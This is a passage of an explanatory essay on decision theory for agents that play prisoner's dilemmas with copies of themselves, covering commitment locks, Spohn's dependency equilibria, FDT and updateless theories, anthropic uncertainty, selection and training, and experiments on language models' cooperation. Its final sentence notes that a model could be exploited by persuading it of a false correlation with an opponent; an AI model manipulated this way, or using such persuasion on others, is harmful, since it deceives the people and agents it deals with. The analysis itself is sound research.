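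The agents would still fail to cooperate if they inspected each other more thoroughly. If each read all of the other's code at eleven, it would see that the causal reasoner was in control and could work out that the other was going to switch. A FairBot that read this code would defect.

Before the inspection, each agent needs to give up the power to rewrite itself, in a way the other can verify. Suppose a lock fixes an agent's code until the game is over, and each agent will cooperate only if it sees that the other has a lock. At ten o'clock, a causal reasoner that expects the other agent to buy a lock would pay any price below 1 for its own.

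A second inspection can sometimes replace the lock. Suppose one agent is sure that the other will keep the matching program and, with probability d, will look again just before noon and defect if it finds a change. The first agent's expected payoff is 3(1 − d) + d, or 3 − 2d, if it switches to defecting and 2 if it keeps its rule, so it keeps the rule if d is above 1/2.

Critch and colleagues recommend that players who can change their own structure do so first and then reveal the result. They argue that this is often feasible, because players in a one-shot game already need some insight into each other to settle on an ordinary Nash equilibrium. But that insight may only be knowledge of what the other plans to do, whereas a program equilibrium requires each player to show code that it can't change later.

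Evidential reasoners that are exact copies don't need the lock, because each takes its own decision to keep its rule as evidence that the other will do the same. But if an evidential reasoner plays against an unrelated agent that has already read its code, its decision to switch may not be evidence about the other's move. In that case it will switch to defection, as a causal reasoner would.

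## Can a causal reasoner cooperate by modelling itself differently?

A causal reasoner defects against its copy because, in its model of the game, its choice has no influence on the other player. That model usually leaves out most of the facts about the reasoner itself, including that its choice has causes, such as its beliefs, its desires and the rule it follows, and that it may not know which of the two players it is. Some theorists think a causal reasoner that took these facts into account could cooperate without binding itself or giving up CDT.

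More self-knowledge doesn't automatically have this effect. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied agents whose model of the world includes predictions of their own acts and a hidden state containing facts about themselves. They found two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices, because an evidential reasoner can treat either its next act or its whole policy as evidence about the hidden state. They found only one for CDT, because a causal reasoner doesn't treat the act it is considering as evidence about the hidden state. It therefore still defects if the hidden state includes the copy's move.

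### Decisions as causes

Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that even causal theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had believed in taking both boxes for more than twenty years. He came to doubt the usual reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, especially when he imagined playing a hundred times. A player who takes both boxes every time ends up with about $100,000 instead of $100 million.

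His argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. By noon the scan is over, so drinking can only make the person sick. Anyone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention, much as Parfit's hitchhiker could not sincerely decide to pay.

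Ordinary causal graphs have nodes for acts and events. Spohn's solution is to add a node for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the act. He calls the resulting graph reflexive. If the person decides before midnight, arrows run from that decision to both the scanner's reading and the drinking the next day. Deciding to drink causes the payment and the sickness, while deciding not to drink causes neither. A person who thinks the money is worth the sickness should therefore decide to drink, and then drink.

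An agent can ask which decision has the best effects, or which act has the best effects. The answers can differ when a decision has effects that don't come about through the act. Spohn holds that the agent should then make the best decision and carry it out.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's success suggests that the prediction and the choice have a common cause. Spohn compares two possibilities:

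- An unknown factor causes both the prediction and the player's decision. Ellery Eells analysed the problem this way in 1982. A player who already knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the factor from its choice, so Eells concluded that even an evidential reasoner should take both boxes.
- The player's decision itself causes both the prediction and the choice. Deciding to take one box then leads the predictor to put the million in the opaque box, so a causal reasoner should decide to take one box.

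The smoking lesion problem has the first structure, so Spohn agrees that the agent should smoke. He contrasts it with a case where the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case, a rational agent would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

One-boxing requires the player to have decided before the prediction, even though it may first hear of the game while standing in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that the player can discover it was committed all along. People believe there are no polar bears in Africa before they consider the question, and he thinks a rational person can similarly have decided to one-box before considering the game. The predictor could observe this person's general rationality and infer the choice. Spohn concedes this may be the weak part of his account.

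Spohn claims to stay within CDT because every arrow in his reflexive graphs is an ordinary causal one. But he needs an unusual convention to get the same advice from a graph without the decision node. When a common cause is removed from a graph, an arrow between its two effects replaces it. This arrow normally runs from the earlier effect to the later one, which here means from the prediction to the choice. A causal reasoner would cut it, because it cuts every arrow that leads into its choice. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the choice to the prediction, so the reasoner keeps it. He doesn't believe in backward causation, and says the arrow only means that the decision caused both.

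A standard causal theorist can accept the reflexive graph and still object to this step. If the player took the second box at the last moment, contrary to its decision, the prediction would not change and the player would be $1,000 richer.

### Entangled players

Spohn had already applied this approach to the prisoner's dilemma in *Dependency Equilibria* (2003). In his graph, each player's decision situation causes that player's move, and a double arrow links the two decision situations. The double arrow represents a period in which the players can influence each other. Neither move affects the other, so Spohn thinks the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. He agrees that both players should defect without the double arrow. A later manuscript with the same title, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of two criminals who have worked together for years. They may have formed linked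 expectations about each other, which they can keep when the police put them in separate cells.

Players linked in this way shouldn't treat each other's moves as independent of their own, so Spohn proposes an alternative to the Nash equilibrium, called a dependency equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's move is best given fixed probabilities for the other's moves. A dependency equilibrium instead assigns a probability to every pair of moves, and any move that a player has some chance of making must give that player the highest expected payoff, conditional on making it.

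Mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma meets this condition. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, where ε is very small. A player's expected payoff is 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. The formal definition lets ε shrink to zero because one cannot condition directly on a move with zero probability.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection is one too. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007), which uses the payoffs of the twin dilemma, describes others between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. For any x between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x and has an expected payoff of 1 + x from either move. When x is 1/2, the probabilities are as follows.

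| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Ann defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/4 and her expected payoff is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4 and her expected payoff is 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5. The players make the same choice three-quarters of the time, which is the threshold Lewis calculated for these payoffs.

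Spohn thinks fully rational players should cooperate, because no dependency equilibrium gives both of them more than mutual cooperation does. Exact copies have a simpler reason to cooperate. If even an unexpected move by one copy would come with the same move by the other, cooperating is always worth 2 and defecting is always worth 1, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

This is the evidential reasoner's calculation. A causal reasoner would apply a different test, as in Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws a pair of moves at random and tells each player only its own move. The moves may be correlated, but a player deciding whether to disobey holds its beliefs about the other's move fixed. Defecting always gains 1 by that test, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

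Spohn and colleagues write that dependency equilibria build on EDT just as Nash equilibria build on CDT, but that they are not committed to EDT, because a common cause could explain why the players' beliefs are linked. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, an online essay, explicitly presents a similar idea as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium to agents that don't follow CDT.

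### Is this commitment under another name?

Spohn's 2003 paper includes a dialogue between a defender of his theory and an opponent. Spohn says he still strongly feels the pull of the opponent's view. The opponent argues that the toxin drinker has to commit himself somehow, for example by telling a friend to return the $10,000 if he doesn't drink. The defender replies that rational people don't need to guard against their own rationality, because seeing that commitment is rational is enough to commit them.

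Spohn does rely on commitment, but he treats it as part of deciding. In his view, an agent who decides on a later act also intends not to reopen the question, and he calls the ability to keep to this intention "commitment power". He thinks Newcomb's problem requires very little of it, the toxin puzzle requires some courage, and resisting the Sirens would require a superhuman amount, which is why Ulysses needed ropes. He identifies this attitude with McClennen's resolute choice, so it raises the same doubt about why an agent should stick to a decision once it would gain by changing its mind.

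The prisoner's dilemma is harder for Spohn. The opponent says that a player who is entangled with another should break the entanglement and defect. Spohn's defender calls this the hardest question of all. In the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, an agent that isn't firmly decided in time loses money, whereas a prisoner who breaks the entanglement harms the other prisoner but apparently not himself. The defender suggests that there may be joint commitments that are irrational for either party to violate, but then claims only that cooperation is at least one rational option. In the 2007 paper, Spohn accepts that the players are free to break the entanglement and will defect if they do.

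For copies, the argument depends on whether the decision comes before or after the copying. The original's state at the moment of copying is a real common cause of both players' moves. If the original had already decided to cooperate, that decision caused both moves. But a standard causal reasoner would also commit itself then, and would use a lock if it expected to change its mind. If the players decide only after the copying, each decision affects only one move, and the original's earlier state corresponds to the unknown factor in Eells's analysis.

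Two agents built from one blueprint have no earlier decision to rely on. Spohn lets an agent date its decision as far back as when it became rational, but even that is too late for these two. He could still say that they are linked because each believes the other is rational. That belief may lead them to expect matching decisions, but it gives neither of them influence over the other.

### Choosing a rule instead of an act

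Another way to enrich the agent's model is to add the rule that produces its act. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary node has a second node that determines how the ordinary node responds to its causes. For a choice, the second node is the agent's decision rule, or policy. Changing this rule can change the forecast, as in Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* distinguishes decision theories by which node in the graph the agent varies and how. An agent can condition on a node, as EDT does with the act, or intervene on it by cutting the arrows into it, as CDT does.

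| Theory | What the agent varies | How | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | act | conditions | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | act | intervenes physically | both | both | defect |
| FDT that updates | act | intervenes logically | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | rule | conditions | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | rule | intervenes physically | one box | one box | defect |
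| FDT | rule | intervenes logically | one box | one box | cooperate |

In this version of the twin dilemma, both players have the same source code, which a compiler turns into a decision rule for each of them. A physical intervention changes the compiled rule for one player but not for its twin. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so it changes both players' rules.

An updateless causal reasoner therefore takes one box but defects against its twin, even though Lewis considered the two problems the same. Its rule affects the predictor but not its twin's rule. Both players' rules come from the same source code, so a physical change could affect both players only if it altered that code before compilation, as an agent does when it modifies itself before someone copies it.

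Neither part of updatelessness, choosing a rule or disregarding observations, matters in the twin dilemma. The players observe nothing before they move, so they have no observations to disregard, and choosing a rule amounts to choosing a single act. Choosing a rule still matters in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to it, but the twin does not respond to the other player's rule. The same is true of the twin version of any game where each player makes one choice without observing anything first.

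The paper describes FDT as a version of CDT that chooses rules and uses logical causation. If we accept this description, a causal theory can recommend cooperation, but only by changing what "causal" means. We could in principle measure the physical effects of an act by finding many similar agents, assigning them acts at random and recording the results. With twins, this experiment would show that making one cooperate lowers its payoff by 1 and doesn't affect the other's move. Nobody has worked out how to measure what would happen if the same code compiled differently everywhere. The paper says this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

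Updateless EDT avoids this difficulty because it needs only observed correlations. The paper also notes that the version of FDT that updates is somewhat similar to Spohn's theory, which is a reason to doubt that Spohn's theory is still a form of CDT.

### Not knowing which player one is

An agent can keep both CDT and the ordinary notion of causation and still cooperate if it is unsure which player it is. Suppose someone copies an agent overnight, and in the morning neither the original nor the copy can tell which it is. Each thinks it has an even chance of being the original, and both care only about the original's payoff.

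| The agent is | Effect of cooperating on the original's payoff | Effect of cooperating on the agent's own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| the original | −1 | −1 |
| the copy | +2 | −1 |
| average at even odds | +0.5 | −1 |

Whatever the other does, the original loses 1 by cooperating, and the copy gives the original 2 by cooperating. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either one, the original's expected gain from cooperation is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so a causal reasoner cooperates. More generally, if c is the agent's probability that it is the copy, the expected gain is 2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1, which is positive whenever c is above 1/3.

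Both players cooperate, and the original gets 2. If they had known their roles, the original would have defected while the copy cooperated, and the original would have got 3.

The last column shows why this doesn't work in the twin dilemma as usually described. If each player cares only about its own payoff, cooperating lowers the reasoner's payoff by 1 whichever player it is, so it defects even if it is unsure which one it is.

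*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a similar calculation for Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others had suggested that a player might be a simulation run by the predictor to make its forecast. If the player is equally likely to be simulated or real, taking one box instead of two gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average. This assumes that the simulated player wants the real one to get the money.

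Cooper and colleagues suggest that a player could identify with a prediction even if the predictor doesn't run a simulation, because the player should perhaps treat anything that is certain to act exactly like it as an exact copy. This claim is much stronger than the claim that the player might be in a simulation. A forecast based on someone's childhood letters, for example, doesn't involve anyone who could wonder whether they are the real player.

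### How likely is it to be the copy?

People disagree about what probability an agent should assign to being a copy when the copy might not exist. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the second room contains the agent's copy or a machine that moves at random. As before, the agent and any copy care only about the original's payoff. The two moves will match three-quarters of the time. Before the coin is flipped, the original's expected payoff is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 from a policy of cooperating and 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5 from a policy of defecting, so the policies are equally good.

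Philosophers disagree about what the agent should believe when it wakes up. "Halfers" say the agent learns nothing about the coin by waking up, so there is still a 1/2 chance that a copy exists and a 1/4 chance that the agent is that copy. "Thirders" count how many agents they expect in each position. There is an original if the coin lands heads, and both an original and a copy if it lands tails, so the agent has a 1/3 chance of being the copy. The expected gain from cooperating is 3c − 1, so a halfer expects to lose 1/4, while a thirder expects to break even.

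Only the thirder agrees with the comparison made in advance. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this result in 1997. When all the correlated choices come from exact copies with the same goal, a causal reasoner with a thirder's beliefs can always accept the policy that is best in advance, meaning that if it expects to follow that policy, it prefers no other act.

### Partners who are only similar

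Cooper and colleagues extend this result to players who are similar but not identical by treating the other player as if it ran simulations of the agent. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora moves twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone.

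Dorothea may randomise, and her policy is evidence about Theodora's. The probability that Theodora cooperates each time she wakes rises along a curve from 1/6 if Dorothea always defects to 5/6 if Dorothea always cooperates. Dorothea can reproduce this curve exactly by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking and follows the majority five-sixths of the time. Over two wakings, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

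The best policy to choose in advance is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and a causal reasoner with these beliefs can accept it. But the reasoner can also accept always defecting, or cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available. CDT evaluates one choice at a time and holds the others fixed, so it tests only whether a small change of policy would help. A small change from either the 36% policy or the 88% policy makes almost no difference.

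If the other player's probabilities change smoothly with the agent's policy, Cooper and colleagues can always find beliefs under which a CDT agent accepts the best policy. Their most general method gives the agent a higher probability of being in a given position the more strongly behaviour there depends on its policy, and it doesn't involve simulations. In a second version of the example, Theodora's probabilities follow a square-root curve, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce. The general method gives Dorothea a 1/6 chance of being herself and a 5/6 chance of being in Theodora's position, and cooperating then has an expected gain of 1/6.

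The method can fail if a tiny change in the agent's policy makes the other player's behaviour change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable set of beliefs works in every such case. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur. They also assume that the players randomise independently each time they choose.

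This approach changes CDT less than Spohn's does. In his model, one decision influences both the choice and the prediction, while here an agent influences only one of them and doesn't know which, so the causal graph needs no unusual arrows. But Cooper and colleagues choose the agent's beliefs to fit the policy, by asking what it would have to believe for CDT to endorse the policy that is best in advance by the evidential standard. In one version, even the number of simulations the agent believes in depends on the policy it expects to follow. A causal reasoner who knows that nobody is simulating it has little independent reason to adopt such beliefs.

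The method also keeps the agent's goal the same in every position. Dorothea is self-interested, and she still counts only her own payoff when she considers that she might be a simulation inside Theodora's reasoning. That makes sense for a simulation, but an exact copy in the second room has its own payoff, and if it is selfish, it has no reason to give up 1 unit to benefit the original.

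## How exact must the copy be, and do its goals and training matter?

Few agents will ever meet an exact copy of themselves. Programs come closest, since people copy them all the time, but two copies may still run with different settings or work for different customers. Such differences can spoil cooperation, because an evidential reasoner relies on its copy to make the same choice, and a causal reasoner that commits itself before being copied relies on its copy to inherit the commitment.

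### Imperfect copies

Suppose a twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, whichever choice that is. If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 when the twin matches it and 0 otherwise, so it expects 2r. If it defects, it gets 1 when the twin matches it and 3 otherwise, so it expects r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. An evidential reasoner cooperates if r is above 3/4, because 2r is then greater than 3 − 2r. A causal reasoner defects for every value of r, including 1.

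*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* gives an example in which two agents' decisions are 80% correlated. If both cooperate, each gets 7, and if both defect, each gets 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. These are the payoffs of the twin dilemma multiplied by 3, with 1 added, so the threshold for cooperating is still 3/4. An FDT agent expects 5.8 from cooperating and 5.2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

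Suppose a causal reasoner can commit to cooperating before it is copied, but the copying is unreliable. The copy inherits the commitment with probability f, and any copy without the commitment defects. An agent that commits has an expected payoff of 2f, while an agent that doesn't gets 1 from mutual defection. Committing is therefore better if f is above 1/2. The threshold is the same for an agent that doesn't know whether the copying has happened yet.

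The thresholds for r and f differ because an agent that defects can expect different payoffs in the two cases. A twin that doesn't always match a defector will sometimes cooperate with it, which gives the defector 3. An uncommitted agent's copy never cooperates, so that agent can't get 3.

One formula covers both cases. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates or commits to cooperating, and let b be that probability if the agent doesn't. The agent's expected payoff is 2a if it cooperates or commits to cooperating and 1 + 2b if it doesn't, so cooperating is better if a − b is more than 1/2.

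| The other player | a | b | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the agent's choice with probability r | r | 1 − r | r > 3/4 |
| Inherits a commitment with probability f; defects without one | f | 0 | f > 1/2 |
| Inherits a commitment with probability f; cooperates a quarter of the time without one | f + (1 − f)/4 | 1/4 | f > 2/3 |
| Is an exact copy with probability z; otherwise a stranger who defects | z | 0 | z > 1/2 |

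Causal and evidential reasoners can both use this formula, but they disagree about which probabilities to put in it. For a causal reasoner, a and b can differ before the copying but are equal after it, no matter how similar the two players are.

The threshold for f also assumes that the agent cares only about the player in its original body. If the copy fails to inherit the commitment, the original gets 0 and the copy gets 3. An agent that cared equally about both would value this outcome at 1.5 on average, more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. It would therefore commit itself no matter how unreliable the copying was.

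Ordinary players may have no good estimate of a or b. In Neal's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Sue know little about how the other decides, and both are certain they will never be in this situation again. Neal argues that defecting is correct for them. An evidential reasoner can agree if it thinks its own choice is little evidence of what a stranger will choose.

### When do two programs compute the same function?

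Besides an estimate of r, an FDT agent needs to know which other things in the world compute its decision function. Exact copies obviously do, but nobody has worked out how to tell in general whether a program that differs from the agent does.

Requiring identical code is too strict, since adding a single comment to a program would mean it no longer counted as a copy. Requiring only that the two programs give the same answer in the current game is too lenient. A machine that always cooperates gives the same answer as an FDT agent that cooperates, but the machine would cooperate whatever the agent did, so the agent does better by defecting against it. Requiring the same answers to every possible question would mean that two agents that differed only in their favourite colour computed different functions. Computer scientists have also proved that no general procedure can tell whether two arbitrary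 programs always give the same answers.

According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the biggest open problem in FDT is that there is no method for detecting these dependencies from data. In simple examples, the theorist avoids this problem by drawing the dependency into the graph by hand.

Some critics say that until someone solves this problem, FDT can guarantee cooperation only between programs with identical source code. They say FDT agents might also cooperate with other programs, but nobody could reliably say when. The critics also warn against imitating an FDT agent's conclusions. Suppose a machine has cooperated with several FDT agents, and a person playing against it cooperates because an FDT agent would. The machine has worked out that the person will cooperate whatever it does, so it defects and the person gets 0. Its move didn't depend on the person's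 move in the way it had depended on the FDT agents' moves.

Defenders of FDT reply that two players need to share only the part of the mind that makes this decision, so an exact copy of the whole mind is a convenient example but isn't required for cooperation. If two people each try to draw a picture that will make a child laugh, they will draw different things, because their drawings depend on their memories, tastes and moods. But if the same two people face a simple game with a table of payoffs, both may reduce it to the same short calculation, which determines both their moves. Similarly, a predictor might know which boxes a player will take without being able to predict what the player would draw.

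This reply makes cooperation possible between very different agents, but only if their decisions come from the short calculation. When people are undecided between causal and evidential decision theory, their choice depends much more on their own personality, and fewer other agents will share the procedure they end up using. It is also unclear where the decision-making part of a mind begins. If it includes everything the agent has seen, two agents with different histories have different procedures, but if it leaves out too much, it may not be able to reach a decision with the time and memory it has.

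One suggestion is that the players build a shared procedure from whatever they both know about each other and let it decide their moves. They wouldn't then have to compare two finished programs. But handing a decision over to a shared procedure is a way of binding oneself, so the suggestion doesn't help causal reasoners who are already in separate rooms.

Similarity can also come in degrees. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. They measure how similar two agents are by how much information one agent's policy provides about the other's. Another version of the measure counts two programs as similar if storing them together takes much less space than storing them separately. Adding a comment to one program barely changes this measure. Agents can become similar because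 they share an origin, like AI systems built from one base model or animals that share genes, or because they separately found the same solution to a task.

Both measures detect dependence, not agreement. Storing FairBot and its mirror image together would take little more space than storing either alone, yet they make opposite moves when they meet. An agent therefore also has to learn whether the other player's move will match its own or oppose it. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can learn this by prediction. They then reason evidentially, so they cooperate with a twin. This method gives an evidential reasoner a principled way to estimate how another player will act, but it doesn't give an FDT agent a way to work out what would change if its function returned a different answer.

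### Shared goals

Copies of an agent share its goals but may still want different outcomes. Two copies of an agent that wants money for a particular hospital want the same thing, but if the agent wants money for itself, each copy wants the money to go to itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may run copies of the same software to act on their behalf. These copies can conflict despite having identical code, because each serves its own user.

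Copies that value the sum of the two payoffs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating adds 1 to that sum whatever the other player does. A causal reasoner with this goal doesn't need to bind itself to cooperate, and it would cooperate with a selfish stranger as well as with a copy.

The essay *cooperation without kindness or strategy* makes a similar point about a person and a clone. If the person regards the clone's interests as their own, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, which requires two players with separate interests. The essay contrasts this with affection and rewards for cooperating, which change what people do in the dilemma but don't remove it.

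The agent doesn't have to care about both players equally. Suppose it values its own payoff plus w times the other player's. Cooperating then changes the value of the outcome by 2w − 1, so a causal reasoner cooperates only if w is above 1/2. A smaller w still reduces how often a twin must match an evidential reasoner for that reasoner to cooperate. If w is 1/4, the twin must match it at least about 64% of the time, instead of the 75% required when w is 0.

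In other games, agents whose goals almost coincide can still do very badly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a level of quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 if it chose the lower level and 2 if they chose the same level. Both get 9 if both choose 7. But either could then get 10 by dropping to 6, and there is the same incentive to undercut at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each of them 2. With more levels, the result is the same even if the bonus is as small as we like compared with the value of good service.

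Exact copies that reason evidentially would both choose level 7, because each expects the other to choose the same level. A causal reasoner would commit to level 7 before being copied, if it could. Nearly shared goals, unlike fully shared ones, therefore don't always remove the need for a binding commitment.

### Selection and training

An agent doesn't have to modify itself if something else chooses its decision rule. Training tries out rules and keeps the ones that score well, and natural selection works similarly. Either can have the same effect as an agent modifying itself before it is copied, but only if a change to the rule reaches both players.

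Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability p, choosing independently in every round. A trainer adjusts p for both copies at once to maximize their average score, which is 1 + p. Because the score rises with p, the trainer raises p to 1.

Now suppose each copy instead adjusts its own p by comparing its average score in rounds when it cooperated with its average in rounds when it defected. These averages are 2p and 2p + 1. Because defecting scores 1 point more, each copy lowers its p until both always defect. The learning copies aim for high scores as much as the trainer does, but each changes only its own p.

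Existing learning methods also differ in this respect. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work showing that softmax Q-learners, which estimate the value of each act from experience and choose acts with higher estimates more often, behave more like causal reasoners. Other methods they cite lead to behaviour like an evidential reasoner's. They add that the philosophical literature gives engineers little guidance on building an agent that cooperates with a copy.

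Under natural selection, an agent usually meets others from a mixed population. If a share x of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random, a cooperator averages a payoff of 2x and a defector 1 + 2x. The defectors spread, even though a population of cooperators would have a higher average payoff. Cooperation spreads only if a cooperator's chance of receiving cooperation exceeds a defector's by more than 1/2, as in the formula for a and b.

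*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates 10,000 agents that can partly recognise one another. At the start, they are split equally between FDT agents, agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect, which stand in for causal reasoners. Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate if the signal is "FDT agent" and defect otherwise. With payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, the expected payoff per game in the first generation is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

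In each generation the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, removes 1%, and changes the type of 0.1% at random. Agents with high scores are more likely to be copied, and those with low scores are more likely to be removed. FDT agents came to dominate the population, though more slowly when the signal was right only about 65% of the time. At 60% or below, the signal was too weak for them to risk cooperating, so they always defected and spread no faster than the causal reasoners. When causal reasoners began with a large majority, FDT agents still took over within 1,500 generations. Without the random changes of type, however, causal reasoners continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

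These results show that selection can favour agents that cooperate with their own kind, but they don't show that selection favours FDT's reasoning. A simple rule of cooperating with anyone who gives the right signal and defecting against everyone else would score just as well in this game. The simulation also leaves out impostors. A mutant that gave the FDT signal and then defected would score 10 against every FDT agent it fooled, and could displace them. An agent that could reliably tell its copies from impostors would not have this problem.

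### Experiments with language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get their dispositions from training and often play against systems much like themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the twin dilemma. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Each model answered ten times at each level.

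When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the similarity scores, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. At 100% it gave the causal reasoner's answer to Hofstadter, that both players would see that defecting is dominant and so both would defect.

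None of the models could bind itself beforehand, so those that cooperated did so by reasoning at the moment of choice. Their written reasoning contains both of the thresholds for imperfect copies. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating (2r) with 1.4 for defecting (3 − 2r) at 80% similarity, a comparison that favors cooperation above 75%. More often, the models assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, which puts the threshold at 50%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5, while cooperating still lowered a player's own payoff by 1, this second threshold fell to 20%, and several models began cooperating at much lower similarity scores.

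The models were less sensitive to where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores when the prompt said that the score came from die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about how another player will act. Wording also affected cooperation. Gemma 4 always cooperated at high similarity when the prompt used wording like "90% similar", but when the prompt used wording like "10% different" instead, it cooperated only if the difference was zero.

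Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of similarity from that of identity. Across more than 200,000 decisions by seven models, they found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a correlated copy of itself. An agent using evidential reasoning would do the same, since only the correlation affects the expected payoff. An opponent could therefore exploit such a model by convincing it of a correlation that doesn't exist.
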